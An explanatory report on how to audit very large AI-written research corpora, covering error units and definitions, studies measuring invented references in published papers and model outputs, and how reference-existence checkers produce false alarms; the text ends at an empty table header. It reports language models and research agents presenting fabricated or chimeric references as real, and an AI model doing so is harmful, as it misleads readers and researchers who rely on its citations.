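# Auditing very large AI-written research corpora that no human will fully read

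## What an audit of an unread corpus must establish

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets it write prose on request. A deep research agent is a system built on such a model that takes a question, searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. It is called an agent because it chooses its own next action. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the same criterion to distinguish an agent from a model that a person prompts at every step. One operator can run thousands of agents at once and produce a corpus, or body of text, that nobody will read in full. An audit uses partial checks to try to learn how far the corpus can be trusted.

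A hypothetical corpus of 10,000 reports, each with 15,000 words and 200 cited claims, contains 150 million words and 2 million cited claims. A claim here is a statement that a checker can judge right or wrong on its own. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At about 240 words a minute, one person would need about 10,400 hours to read the corpus once, or some five years of full-time work. Reading alone catches only the errors that a reader notices without looking anything up. Checking every claim at ten minutes each would take about 333,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 167 people.

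Ten minutes per claim is a guess in the middle of a wide range. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators needed about three minutes per claim, but they worked from a prepared list of up to ten web pages. At their pace the corpus would take 100,000 hours. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), annotators split the text into claims and found the evidence themselves, and a document of roughly 400 words took more than four hours. At that rate the corpus would take 1.5 million hours. Even that may be too low for technical reports. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues write in *DeepFact* (2026) that a single claim can take hours. Text length is a poor guide to checking time. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that the time depends on how novel the material is, what evidence exists, how much the checker knows and what is at stake.

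*The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a survey in which 46 percent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that saved time checking its output. An AI judge, a language model that grades claims or texts, could reduce this work. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) uses one to decide whether sources support the claims that cite them. An AI judge can grade 2 million claims, but it makes errors, and someone has to measure them before its totals mean much.

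Corpora of this size already exist. One is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. The language model Grok writes and maintains its entries, many of them adapted from Wikipedia. Grokipedia had 885,279 entries when Tuquero reviewed some of them for the fact-checking site PolitiFact (*Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, 2025), and more than 6 million by August 2026 (DiResta and Robertson, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, 2026). Its entries cite twice as many sources as Wikipedia's, but *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that a smaller share of those sources are reliable.

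Grokipedia also shows that a corpus can change during an audit. DiResta and Robertson describe an apparent mass rewrite in March 2026, then a halt to all updates from late April. Edits that the public log had listed as accepted later appeared as rejected, in several cases even though the entry contained the new wording. Updates resumed in late September, as Adair noted in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026). An error rate measured in February 2026 would describe text that was partly gone by April, so an auditor has to save a dated copy and audit that.

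### Three goals that need different work

One client may want an estimate of the error rate, the share of claims that are wrong under a stated definition. Another only has to decide whether to accept a batch of reports or send it back. An editor wants to find and correct individual errors. People often mistake success at one of these tasks for success at another.

If an auditor carefully checks 1,000 claims drawn at random from the 2 million and finds 50 wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 5 percent, or about 100,000 wrong claims in the corpus. That is a good answer for a client who asked how bad the corpus is, but it helps the editor very little, because about 99,950 of the errors have not been found. Correcting the other 50 lowers the rate only to 4.9975 percent. The rate also doesn't show where the remaining errors are. It would be 5 percent if every report had ten wrong claims,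 or if 500 reports were entirely wrong and the other 9,500 had no errors, and an editor would handle those two cases very differently.

Manufacturers have long had to decide whether to accept or reject a batch. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards institute, describes an early use of sampling to test bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship and testing none risked failures in battle. Checking a claim does not destroy it, but checking every claim in a large corpus would take too long and cost too much, and NIST lists both as reasons to sample. The page stresses that the purpose is to decide whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality.

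Deciding whether to accept a corpus can take fewer checks than estimating its error rate. Suppose the rule is to accept the invented corpus if a sample of 1,000 claims contains no more than 30 wrong ones. The inspector can stop at the 31st error because the corpus has already failed, but someone who wants a precise rate has to keep checking. If the sample contains only 20 wrong claims, the corpus passes with an estimated 40,000 errors in it. Whether that is tolerable depends on what people will do with the reports, so the threshold of 30 has to be based on that use.

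Hunting for errors has the opposite weakness. A checker who goes straight to the suspicious passages will find more mistakes per hour than one who samples at random, but can infer little from them about how often ordinary passages are wrong. Tuquero compared Grokipedia entries with their Wikipedia counterparts and found several kinds of fault. The article does not give an error rate for Grokipedia's 885,279 entries, and readers should not derive one from its findings.

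### What to settle before drawing a sample

Before seeing the results, the auditor has to choose the unit being audited, the definition of an error, the grades of severity and the authority that decides what is true. Choosing them afterwards can change the error rate substantially, whether or not the auditor intends it.

The effect of the unit is easiest to see in a short text. Here is an invented paragraph from one of the 10,000 reports:

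According to the 2019 county survey, the Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and carries 12,000 vehicles a day. It replaced a ferry that had run since 1840, according to Dunn's history of the river. Engineers renewed its deck in 1978 and its piers in 1994, according to their 1995 report. The county will repaint it and replace its lamps in 2027, according to the budget.

All four documents exist. The engineers' report, however, gives 1987 for the deck, and the agent has swapped two digits. Everything else is right.

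| Unit | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 1 | 67 | 1.5% |
| Claim | 1 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Sentence | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Reference, tested for existence | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Paragraph | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If 1 percent of the claims in a corpus are wrong and the errors are independent, each 200-claim report has about a 13 percent chance (0.99^200) of containing no errors. A vendor could therefore advertise that 99 percent of claims are correct, a critic could reply that about 87 percent of reports contain an error, and both would be right.

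Published studies use different units. Huang and colleagues grade whole sentences, and fail a sentence if any part of it is bad, because splitting sentences into smaller claims introduces new mistakes. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* grades each pair of claim and source, so a claim with three citations counts three times. Auditors also need a rule for repeated claims. The Grokipedia entry on the journalist Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, explains that site's rating scale eight times. Had the explanation been wrong, it could have counted as one error or eight. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* removes duplicate claims before counting.

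What counts as an error matters as much as the unit. Adair counted 32 errors in that 5,600-word entry, or one for every 175 words. Only seven were hallucinations, details that a model makes up and presents as fact, such as an award from Manhattan College that he never won. An auditor who looked only for hallucinations would have missed more than three quarters of the errors. Caulfield, who writes about how readers check information online, likewise warns against assuming that every AI error is a hallucination. *DeepFact* lists a much wider range of errors, including citations to the wrong source, reversed cause and effect, separate facts merged into one misleading claim, and qualifiers in the source that the report omits.

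A second Grokipedia entry merges Adair with a baseball player and coach of the same name who died in 2002. Adair gave up counting its errors. Some of the baseball details may well be correct for the player, so an auditor could count the errors as dozens of wrong claims or as one mistaken identity.

Definitions also have to cover claims that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. In *DEER* (2025), graders label a claim as supported if the cited document clearly and directly contains the claim's core facts, and as unsupported otherwise. *CompareDR* (2026) also has labels for partial support, contradiction and too little material to judge, and its grading instructions say that failure to retrieve a source is not a contradiction. If a source supports half of a sentence and doesn't address the other half, the sentence is partly supported under *CompareDR* but fails under the sentence rule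 of Huang and colleagues. Under *DEER*, the result depends on whether the missing half is part of the core facts. None of these rules is wrong, but error rates measured under different rules are not comparable.

Auditors can adapt industry's method of grading defects to grade the severity of errors. ASTM (2010), a technical standards organization, classes a defect as major if it is likely to cause failure or make the product materially less usable, and as minor if it is not; critical defects rank above both. In a text, the grade depends on the reader's purpose. The wrong year for the bridge deck hardly matters in a guidebook, but it is a major error in a maintenance plan that schedules the next deck by the age of the last one. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* instead grades claims by importance, separating those that answer the user's question from those that add background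 and those that are irrelevant. Either scheme lets an auditor report serious errors separately, so that they aren't obscured by a large number of correct but trivial claims.

An audit also needs a final authority on what is true. This can be the cited document, the wider literature, a panel of specialists or an AI judge, and the choice affects how firm the verdicts are. When *DEER* had two people judge 100 claims against the cited documents only, they agreed with a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists the harder question of whether claims in their own fields were correct, and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists got 60.8 percent of those right. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that an audit that promises verdicts on truth needs a procedure for reopening a disputed judgment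 when someone has better evidence.

### Four questions about a cited claim

An audit must establish whether the cited sources exist, whether they support the claims, whether the claims are true, and whether the text as a whole is fair and complete. A text can do well on any three of these and badly on the fourth, so each needs its own figure.

Suppose a report correctly states that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level, but cites a paper that does not exist. Any physics textbook would support the claim, but the reference is still called fabricated, and a reader cannot follow it up.

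A real source can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. In Grokipedia's entry on the Canadian singer Feist, Tuquero found a statement that her father died in May 2021, cited to a list of indie rock songs that Vice published in 2017. The date may be correct, but a list from 2017 cannot document it, and someone who checks only whether the link works would accept the citation. For this reason, *CompareDR* judges whether a claim is true separately from whether its citation supports it. A grader may use other sources to decide whether the claim is true, but not to make up for a citation that fails to support it.

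PolitiFact's own review of Grokipedia shows how a source can support a false claim. The first version faulted Grokipedia for the order in which it presented the Nobel Prizes. Grokipedia was right, since physics traditionally comes first, and PolitiFact removed the passage in December 2025. A research report that repeated the criticism in November would have cited a real article that fully supported a false claim. Huang and colleagues object to citation checking because the cited source may be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen, and because the method skips claims without a citation. Grokipedia's entry "Monday" had no references, while the nearly identical Wikipedia article listed 22, so a citation audit would have found no errors in Grokipedia's entry.

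Checking whether a claim is true is even harder when it rests on the agent's own calculation or experiment, because the checker needs the records of the run. Ding and colleagues examined 24 AI research systems and found that 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a result.

A text can be unfair even when every sentence in it is correct. Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him, but he thinks it dwells on trivial events, underplays larger ones and contains no criticism of his work. The consequences can be worse in a research corpus. A report on a drug might accurately describe three successful trials, with sound citations, and leave out five trials in which the drug had no effect. A checker who samples individual claims from that report will pass them all. To catch the omission, someone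 has to read the whole report and know about the five missing trials.

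## How often references are invented

Whether a cited work exists is the easiest of the four questions to check at scale, and several teams have checked it in large sets of published papers. Their estimates range from about one invented reference in 24,000 to one in 50. Language models that supply references from memory, without a search engine, invent a far larger share. In tests from 2026, that share ranged from under a tenth to nearly all.

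### Two audits that disagree

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated from 2020 to 2025. Some of the papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The rest were a random tenth of the papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

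The team extracted the title of each reference and looked for a similar one in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of scholarly work. This matched 95.1 percent of the references. Much of the remainder consisted of entries such as newspaper articles, which scholarly catalogues don't list, or titles that the software had misread. A language model removed the entries that were probably not academic references, which left 2.33 percent unmatched, and a second search with cleaned-up titles reduced this to 1.54 percent. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted any reference that had a matching record there or whose title several papers had cited.

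In papers from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a fairly steady share of references had no match, because of formatting faults and works that no catalogue covers. Zhao and colleagues treat that share as background and count only the excess above it as hallucinated. As a hypothetical example, if 1.0 percent of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4 percent had none in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.4 percent. The method gives a rate for the whole literature but can't identify which unmatched references are invented.

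| Source | References checked | Estimated share invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

The steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024. If the trends up to August continued to December, 146,932 of them entered the four sources in 2025.

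The other audit appeared in *The Lancet* the same month, May 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four co-authors examined the open-access part of PubMed Central from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. This collection held 2.5 million papers with 125.6 million references, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The team checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number that the US index of biomedical literature assigns to each article. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. Software fetched the record under each identifier and compared it with the reference in the paper. If the two didn't match and further filters found no harmless explanation, the software searched PubMed, Google Scholar and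 two other databases. The team classed a reference as fabricated if none of the databases listed it, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under a different identifier.

The study found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one of them. The figure for 2025 was one paper in 458, and for early 2026, up to mid-February, it was one in 277. Review articles, which doctors and guideline writers use as summaries of the evidence, had a rate 57 percent higher than other papers.

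The two audits cover much of the same literature, yet Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what the Lancet audit found in more than three years. Part of the gap comes from scaling. The Lancet figure is a plain count, while the 8,140 must be a projection from a tenth of the papers to all of them, because 0.27 percent of an average month's references in Zhao and colleagues' sample is only about 760.

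Scaling also cannot explain why the rates differ. Papers in the PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27 percent is roughly 1,390 invented references per 10,000 papers. The Lancet audit found 51.3 per 10,000 at the end of 2025, which is lower by a factor of about 27.

Most of that difference probably comes from the identifiers. A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so an invented reference could enter the Lancet audit only if it carried another article's number. The model that invented the reference may have supplied that number, or matching software at the publisher or the archive may have added it later, as a reader argued in a comment on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. The audit left out 28.5 million references with no identifier, where one would expect to find most of the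 invented ones.

The two teams also count different things. Each of the 4,046 is a particular reference that anyone can look up. The Lancet team found that 91 percent of its system's flags were right, but did not measure how many invented references the system missed. Zhao and colleagues' excess includes the effect of anything that made references harder to match after 2022.

Their estimate therefore depends on gaps in the catalogue staying constant, because subtracting a baseline does not correct for gaps that grow. In an extreme case from law, *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same AI-written text against two versions of one national registry of court decisions, built ten weeks apart, and the measured rate of invented citations fell from 15–21 percent to 0.1–1.1 percent. Zhao and colleagues' method also misses some invented references, because it accepts an invented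 title once several papers have repeated it and passes any real title with false authors. They also found higher rates in fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing, which a cataloguing problem alone would not predict. The Lancet count is best treated as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' figure is probably closer to the truth for the literature as a whole, though less certain than its six digits suggest.

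### Smaller counts, checked by hand

At conferences, there are few enough suspect references for people to check each one. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. They confirmed invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.28 to 2.59 percent of papers. These are minimum figures because the team checked only references that mentioned arXiv or the conferences' own publications.

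Their hand checks also show that a single failed match is weak evidence of an invented reference. Of the 2,256 papers in which software had flagged exactly one reference, only about 5 percent contained an invention, compared with 59 of the 77 papers with four or more flags.

GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Its staff confirmed 100 probable fabricated references in 53 papers. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) judged 66 of these to be entirely invented. Another 27 mixed real and false details, for instance by crediting real researchers with a paper they never wrote. A fabricated reference assembled from parts of real publications is called chimeric, and it is harder to spot because a reader may recognise the names.

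Computing education has fewer cases so far. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) searched 113,588 references from the field's conferences and journals since 2021 and confirmed 30 hallucinated ones in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. The SIGCSE Technical Symposium had the most cases, and its number rose from 3 to 17 in a year. Thirteen of the 30 references matched no real publication. The other 17 had a real title but at least some false authors, so a search by title alone, such as Zhao and colleagues ran, would have accepted them.

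### What moderators, reviewers and publishers catch

Zhao and colleagues compared accepted arXiv papers with 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, the rejected manuscripts had an invention rate of 2.2 percent, several times that of the accepted ones. Moderators don't audit reference lists, so they were presumably reacting to other faults. Even so, an estimated 78.8 percent of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed moderation.

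Peer review removes few of the rest. The team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions later published in journals, and 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references were still there. At NeurIPS, three to five expert reviewers had read each of the 53 affected papers. A journal's standing doesn't help a reader much either, because rates were higher in the bottom tenth of biomedical journals by impact and lower in the top tenth, but showed no consistent trend in between.

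Invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points over the study period, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. On SSRN, the share with at least half unmatched rose by 2 points, but the share with up to a tenth unmatched still grew faster. In the Lancet audit, 91 percent of affected papers had only one or two fabricated references.

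When invented references are spread thinly across a corpus, it is hard to clean the corpus by removing its worst documents. Suppose references in the hypothetical corpus were invented at arXiv's rate of 0.39 percent, independently of one another. With 200 references per report, about 54 percent of the reports would contain at least one invented reference, and few would contain enough to look suspicious.

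Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the papers with fabricated references at the time of the Lancet audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's announcement of the results. One of these papers had 18 fabricated references out of 30.

Editors disagree on the remedy. In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, called for retracting any paper that contains a hallucinated reference. Topaz told Retraction Watch that he would retract a paper whose conclusions depend on the fabricated references, but that a correction may be enough for one or two incidental ones. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, criticised the audit for not separating incidental references from those that support a paper's conclusions. His objection matters for estimating how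 much harm the 4,046 references do, but it doesn't affect the count.

Some venues have begun to screen for invented references or punish authors who submit them. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations, although *HALLMARK* (2026) notes that the organisers reported a significant rate of false alarms. Denny and colleagues mention that arXiv has proposed lengthy bans for authors who submit fabricated references. Delay makes invented references harder to catch. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that exist only as entries in other papers' reference lists, so a careless checker may now find a listing for something nobody wrote.

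### References that models give on request

Rates of invented references are much higher in tests that ask a model for references and check everything it returns than in published papers, where authors have chosen many of the references themselves and removed some of the bad ones. Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 had invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 18 percent, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026). Those models are outdated, but rates have remained high in newer models that work without search.

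Naser asked ten models for references in four fields and searched for those references in three databases. The share with no confirmed match ranged from 11.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Haiku 3.5 did better than Haiku 4.5, at 48.8 percent. These figures are somewhat too high, because a follow-up search found that 8 of 75 supposedly invented references were real. All ten models did worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work.

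Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested models directly. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, they removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. Across all 26 models, 55.4 percent of responses named a paper that the team could not find in any of four databases. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 percent. The worst, a small model called Ministral 3B, reached 98.4 percent.

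Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2 percent, partly because it declined to answer 52.1 percent of the time. Of the references it gave, 21.3 percent were fabricated.

References to real papers sometimes had false details. Responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included a real paper with a working identifier 75.8 percent of the time, but the journal, year and authors were all correct in 48.1 percent of responses. Across the models, the usual error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors.

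GPT-5.5 did better on an easier task. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave it the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. The model could offer the references it knew best, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference that fit one gap in one passage. At the low reasoning-effort setting, which limits how much the model computes before answering, the researchers verified 78.3 percent of the references and could not resolve 12.4 percent. At the high setting, they verified 84.8 percent and could not resolve 6.8 percent. The rest were possible matches. An unresolved reference may still be real, so 6.8 percent is not quite a fabrication rate.

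How often references are invented also depends on the subject and the model. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models for recent papers on the intensive care of brain injuries and similar conditions. Two specialists checked all 300 references by hand and judged 8 percent of DeepSeek-V3's to be complete fabrications, compared with 27 percent of GPT-5.3's and 50 percent of Grok-4's. These percentages are rough because each model supplied only 100 references. DeepSeek-V3's lower rate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 was not statistically significant.

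The number of invented references can rise even when the rate of invention falls. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared openly available models from 2025 with their 2026 successors, all without internet access. The newer models cited so much more that the number of fake references per answer grew in every pair, even where the share of fakes did not. *ResearchMath-14K* conjectures that training with search tools taught the models to cite routinely, and that they keep doing so when the tools are missing.

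Deep research agents can search, so their rates are the most relevant to a corpus of agent-written reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten systems from 2025. It counted an address as hallucinated if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy. By that test, 3.0 to 13.3 percent of the addresses were hallucinated. The measure is imperfect in both directions, since the archive misses some real pages and a wrong address may belong to a real article.

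The two deep research agents together hallucinated 10.7 percent of the addresses they cited, against 4.8 percent for the eight simpler systems that search once and answer. This difference is weaker evidence about agents in general than it seems, because it comes from one agent. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited 113 addresses per question, nearly three quarters of the agents' total, and hallucinated 13.3 percent of them. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 percent, lower than most of the simpler systems.

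If each cited claim had one address, the hypothetical corpus would contain about 70,000 nonexistent addresses at the OpenAI agent's rate and 266,000 at the Google agent's. Newer agents may do better, and much depends on whether the agent tests its own links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of links that failed fell from between 5 and 16 percent to under 1 percent. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of links, many of them behind paywalls or on sites that block automated visitors.

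## Checking that a cited work exists

An existence checker is a program that searches catalogues and the web for each work in a reference list. It can miss invented references and flag real ones. Because invented references are rare, even a checker that seldom flags real works can produce more false alarms than correct detections. In 2026 one researcher withdrew a published estimate that was more than a hundred times too high because the software behind it had flagged real works.

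### From reference to verdict

The checker must first extract each reference and split it into title, authors, year, venue and any identifier. This is easiest with the author's original reference file, where the fields are often labelled. In a PDF, spaces disappear and entries run together. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) compared three extractors for its checker, CiteTracer. One that used only fixed rules extracted the author names correctly in 85.6 percent of entries. Having a language model reread the same text raised this to 98.2 percent. Auditors of agent-written reports can usually avoid most of these errors by asking for the original text files.

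Next, the checker looks up any identifier in the reference. Publishers register a permanent code, called a DOI, for most journal articles, and arXiv gives each preprint a number. A working code may belong to a different article, so the checker has to compare the registered title with the one in the reference. The procedure in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (İlter, 2026) tries the DOI first and then the arXiv number. It also compares the reference with a preprint's original title, because authors sometimes rename their papers.

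Cited titles seldom match the recorded ones letter for letter, so checkers use a similarity score. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) counts the single-character changes that turn one title into the other, divides by the length of the longer title and subtracts the result from one. İlter treats a similarity of 85 percent or more as a match and 50 to 85 percent as a partial match. Titles of different papers can still score high. The invented titles "Large language models for clinical decision support in oncology" and "Large language models for clinical decision support in radiology" differ by four changes in 64 characters, so they are 94 percent similar. İlter therefore also requires every longer word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record.

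If the identifier doesn't establish whether the work exists, the checker searches for the title in several indexes, since none is complete. Li and colleagues start with the source that takes the least effort to search, a store of works they have already verified. They then try any links in the reference, eight scholarly databases and finally a general web search, stopping as soon as they confirm that the work exists. The checker in *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took 11.2 seconds to check ten references. At that speed, checking the hypothetical corpus would take 26 days if each of its 2 million cited claims had one reference. A store of verified works would shorten this where reports cite the same papers.

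The checker should then compare the authors, even when the title matches, because some invented references attach false authors to a real title. The comparison has to allow for initials, shortened author lists and different spellings of a name. A person should look into any cases still unresolved by searching publishers' sites and conference programmes. Most of these cases turn out to be harmless. Denny and colleagues confirmed only 30 hallucinated references among 225 candidates with suspect author details and another 239 whose titles a search could not find.

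### Missing works and failed searches

"Not found" should mean that every search ran and none returned the work. If a database timed out or refused the request, the checker should record that the reference could not be checked. İlter's procedure makes this distinction and puts web pages, software and datasets in a separate class, because scholarly indexes often don't list them. *RefVerifier* (2026) has an "unvalidatable" class for items such as unpublished manuscripts. Li and colleagues use a "potential" class for cases that a person needs to review, such as an author listed as Kate in the reference and Katherine in the record.

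Checkers wrongly flag many real works when they treat a failed search as evidence that a work was invented. *HALLMARK* tested language models that could make up to five database lookups for each reference. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup returned nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 43.1 percent of real references with the lookups, compared with 12.7 percent without them. Because real papers are often missing from one database, it is safer to flag a reference only when all the sources lack it or when a record contradicts it.

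Even a thorough search sometimes can't settle whether a cited work exists. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, all 54 legal provisions missing from the smaller registry were real. Only four provisions were missing from the larger one. Two of those had article numbers beyond the end of the legal code, and one was a real article that no court decision in the registry had cited. The fourth may have been a repealed provision, but this could not be confirmed.

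How unresolved references are counted can also make a checker look better or worse than it is. In *AI-Powered Citation Auditing*, Janse van Rensburg (2025) had an AI agent check 1,212 references in 24 published papers and reported fewer than five false alarms, a rate below 0.5 percent. People verified only a sample of the agent's results. The agent confirmed an average of 91.7 percent of the references, and many of the rest were probably real works in other languages or reports that the indexes don't cover. If every unconfirmed reference had counted as a flag, the false-alarm rate could have been close to 8 percent.

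### A 17 percent estimate that fell to 0.14

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 recent survey papers on language models led to no identifiable work, and took this as evidence of widespread hallucination. A reader then asked how the figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of failures. İlter re-examined the data and withdrew the result in a second version, published in November.

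The first version had extracted references from PDFs. Its software recovered nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, so the 17 percent applied only to the other 34. From those it took 5,514 citation strings and classed 939 as phantoms. İlter checked these against the surveys' original bibliography files and found that none was fabricated. Software confirmed 652 as real works. Another 208 matched no reference and were probably scraps of tables, captions and broken lines. The remaining 79 included real works with faulty identifiers and items that indexes don't cover.

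The first version had listed 154 citations as broken links. In 116 of them, the software had read past the end of the DOI into the next word, because extracting text from a PDF can delete the space between them. It looked up a valid DOI with "URLhttps" stuck to the end, got no result and recorded a hallucinated identifier. Another 33 identifiers were cut short.

For the second version, İlter read the bibliographies from the source files and extracted 9,281 references from all 50 papers. Software verified 8,645 of them. İlter judged 13 references to be fabricated, which is 0.14 percent of the 9,012 that remained after excluding 269 that were not scholarly works or could not be checked. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.08 to 0.25 percent.

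The automated first pass did not reliably identify the 13 fabricated references. It put 49 references in the two classes that suggested fabrication, but only five of those were fabricated. The other eight fabrications were among the 277 partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. İlter found the fabrications by reviewing 326 references after a second search. Of the 326, 189 were real works under the cited title or a later one, 79 were items such as blog posts and theses, and 19 were real papers missing from the indexes.

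Nine of the 13 references were chimeric, meaning they mixed real details with invented ones. One credited a paper on a method called REPE to Zhang, Chen and Zhao and gave a plausible DOI for a 2024 conference. REPE exists, but Zhu and five co-authors published it under another title at a different conference. Another reference gave the correct arXiv number for Self-Refine, a real paper from 2023, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. That number leads to a real paper on the right subject, so a checker that only tests whether identifiers work would pass the reference.

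The automated author comparison flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. For five others, the software couldn't find the real paper from the altered title, so it had no author list to compare. It accepted the last two as retitled versions of real papers.

Eleven of the 13 fabrications came from two surveys, and 46 of the 50 surveys had none. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that invented references are spread thinly, because even in the two worst surveys only about 2 percent of the references were fabricated. But the confidence interval is too narrow for predicting the rate in other surveys, because it was calculated as if the 9,012 references were independent, and the fabrications are clustered. One more survey like the worst, which had seven fabrications, would have raised the count from 13 to 20.

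An AI assistant, Claude, helped prepare the verdicts on the 326 references, and İlter reviewed them. No second person checked the verdicts, and 280 of them were based on the record the software had found and on general knowledge of the literature, without a separate search. The 0.14 percent may also be too low, because İlter's procedure compares authors only for references that have already failed the title and identifier checks. A reference with a real title and invented authors therefore counts as verified. More than half of the hallucinated references that Denny and colleagues confirmed were of that kind.

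### Why most flags can be wrong

Two rates describe a checker's performance. The catch rate is the share of fabricated references that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real references that it flags by mistake. Suppose that 0.14 percent of references are fabricated, as in İlter's surveys, and that a checker has a catch rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent. For 100,000 references, the expected results are:

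| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 126 | 14 | 140 |
| Real | 499 | 99,361 | 99,860 |
| Total | 625 | 99,375 | 100,000 |

Only 126 of the 625 flagged references are fabricated, about one in five. Real references outnumber fabricated ones by about 700 to one, so even though the checker wrongly flags only half a percent of the real ones, those false flags outnumber the correct ones by about four to one. A pass is much more reliable, because only 14 of the 99,375 references that pass are fabricated.

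If *p* is the share of references that are fabricated, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In this example, raising the catch rate to 100 percent increases that share only from 20 to 22 percent, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent increases it to 56 percent. The share is also much higher in a collection with more fabricated references. At the 1.91 percent that Zhao and colleagues estimated for SSRN, about 78 percent of the same checker's flags would be correct.

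With one reference for each cited claim, the hypothetical corpus would contain 2,800 fabricated references, and the checker would flag about 12,500 references in all. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 2,100 hours to review them, or one year of full-time work, and the checker would still have missed 280 fabrications. An auditor who skipped this review and reported the share of flagged references as the fabrication rate would publish 0.63 percent instead of 0.14 percent. An auditor who has measured how often the checker misses fabrications and how often it flags real references can correct the total, as with an AI judge, but still won't know which flags are right.

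### How current tools perform

A false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent is optimistic for current tools. The table gives results from three sets of tests, each with its own references. The faulty references include some that cite invented works and some that cite real works with wrong details.

| Tool | Test | Faulty references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
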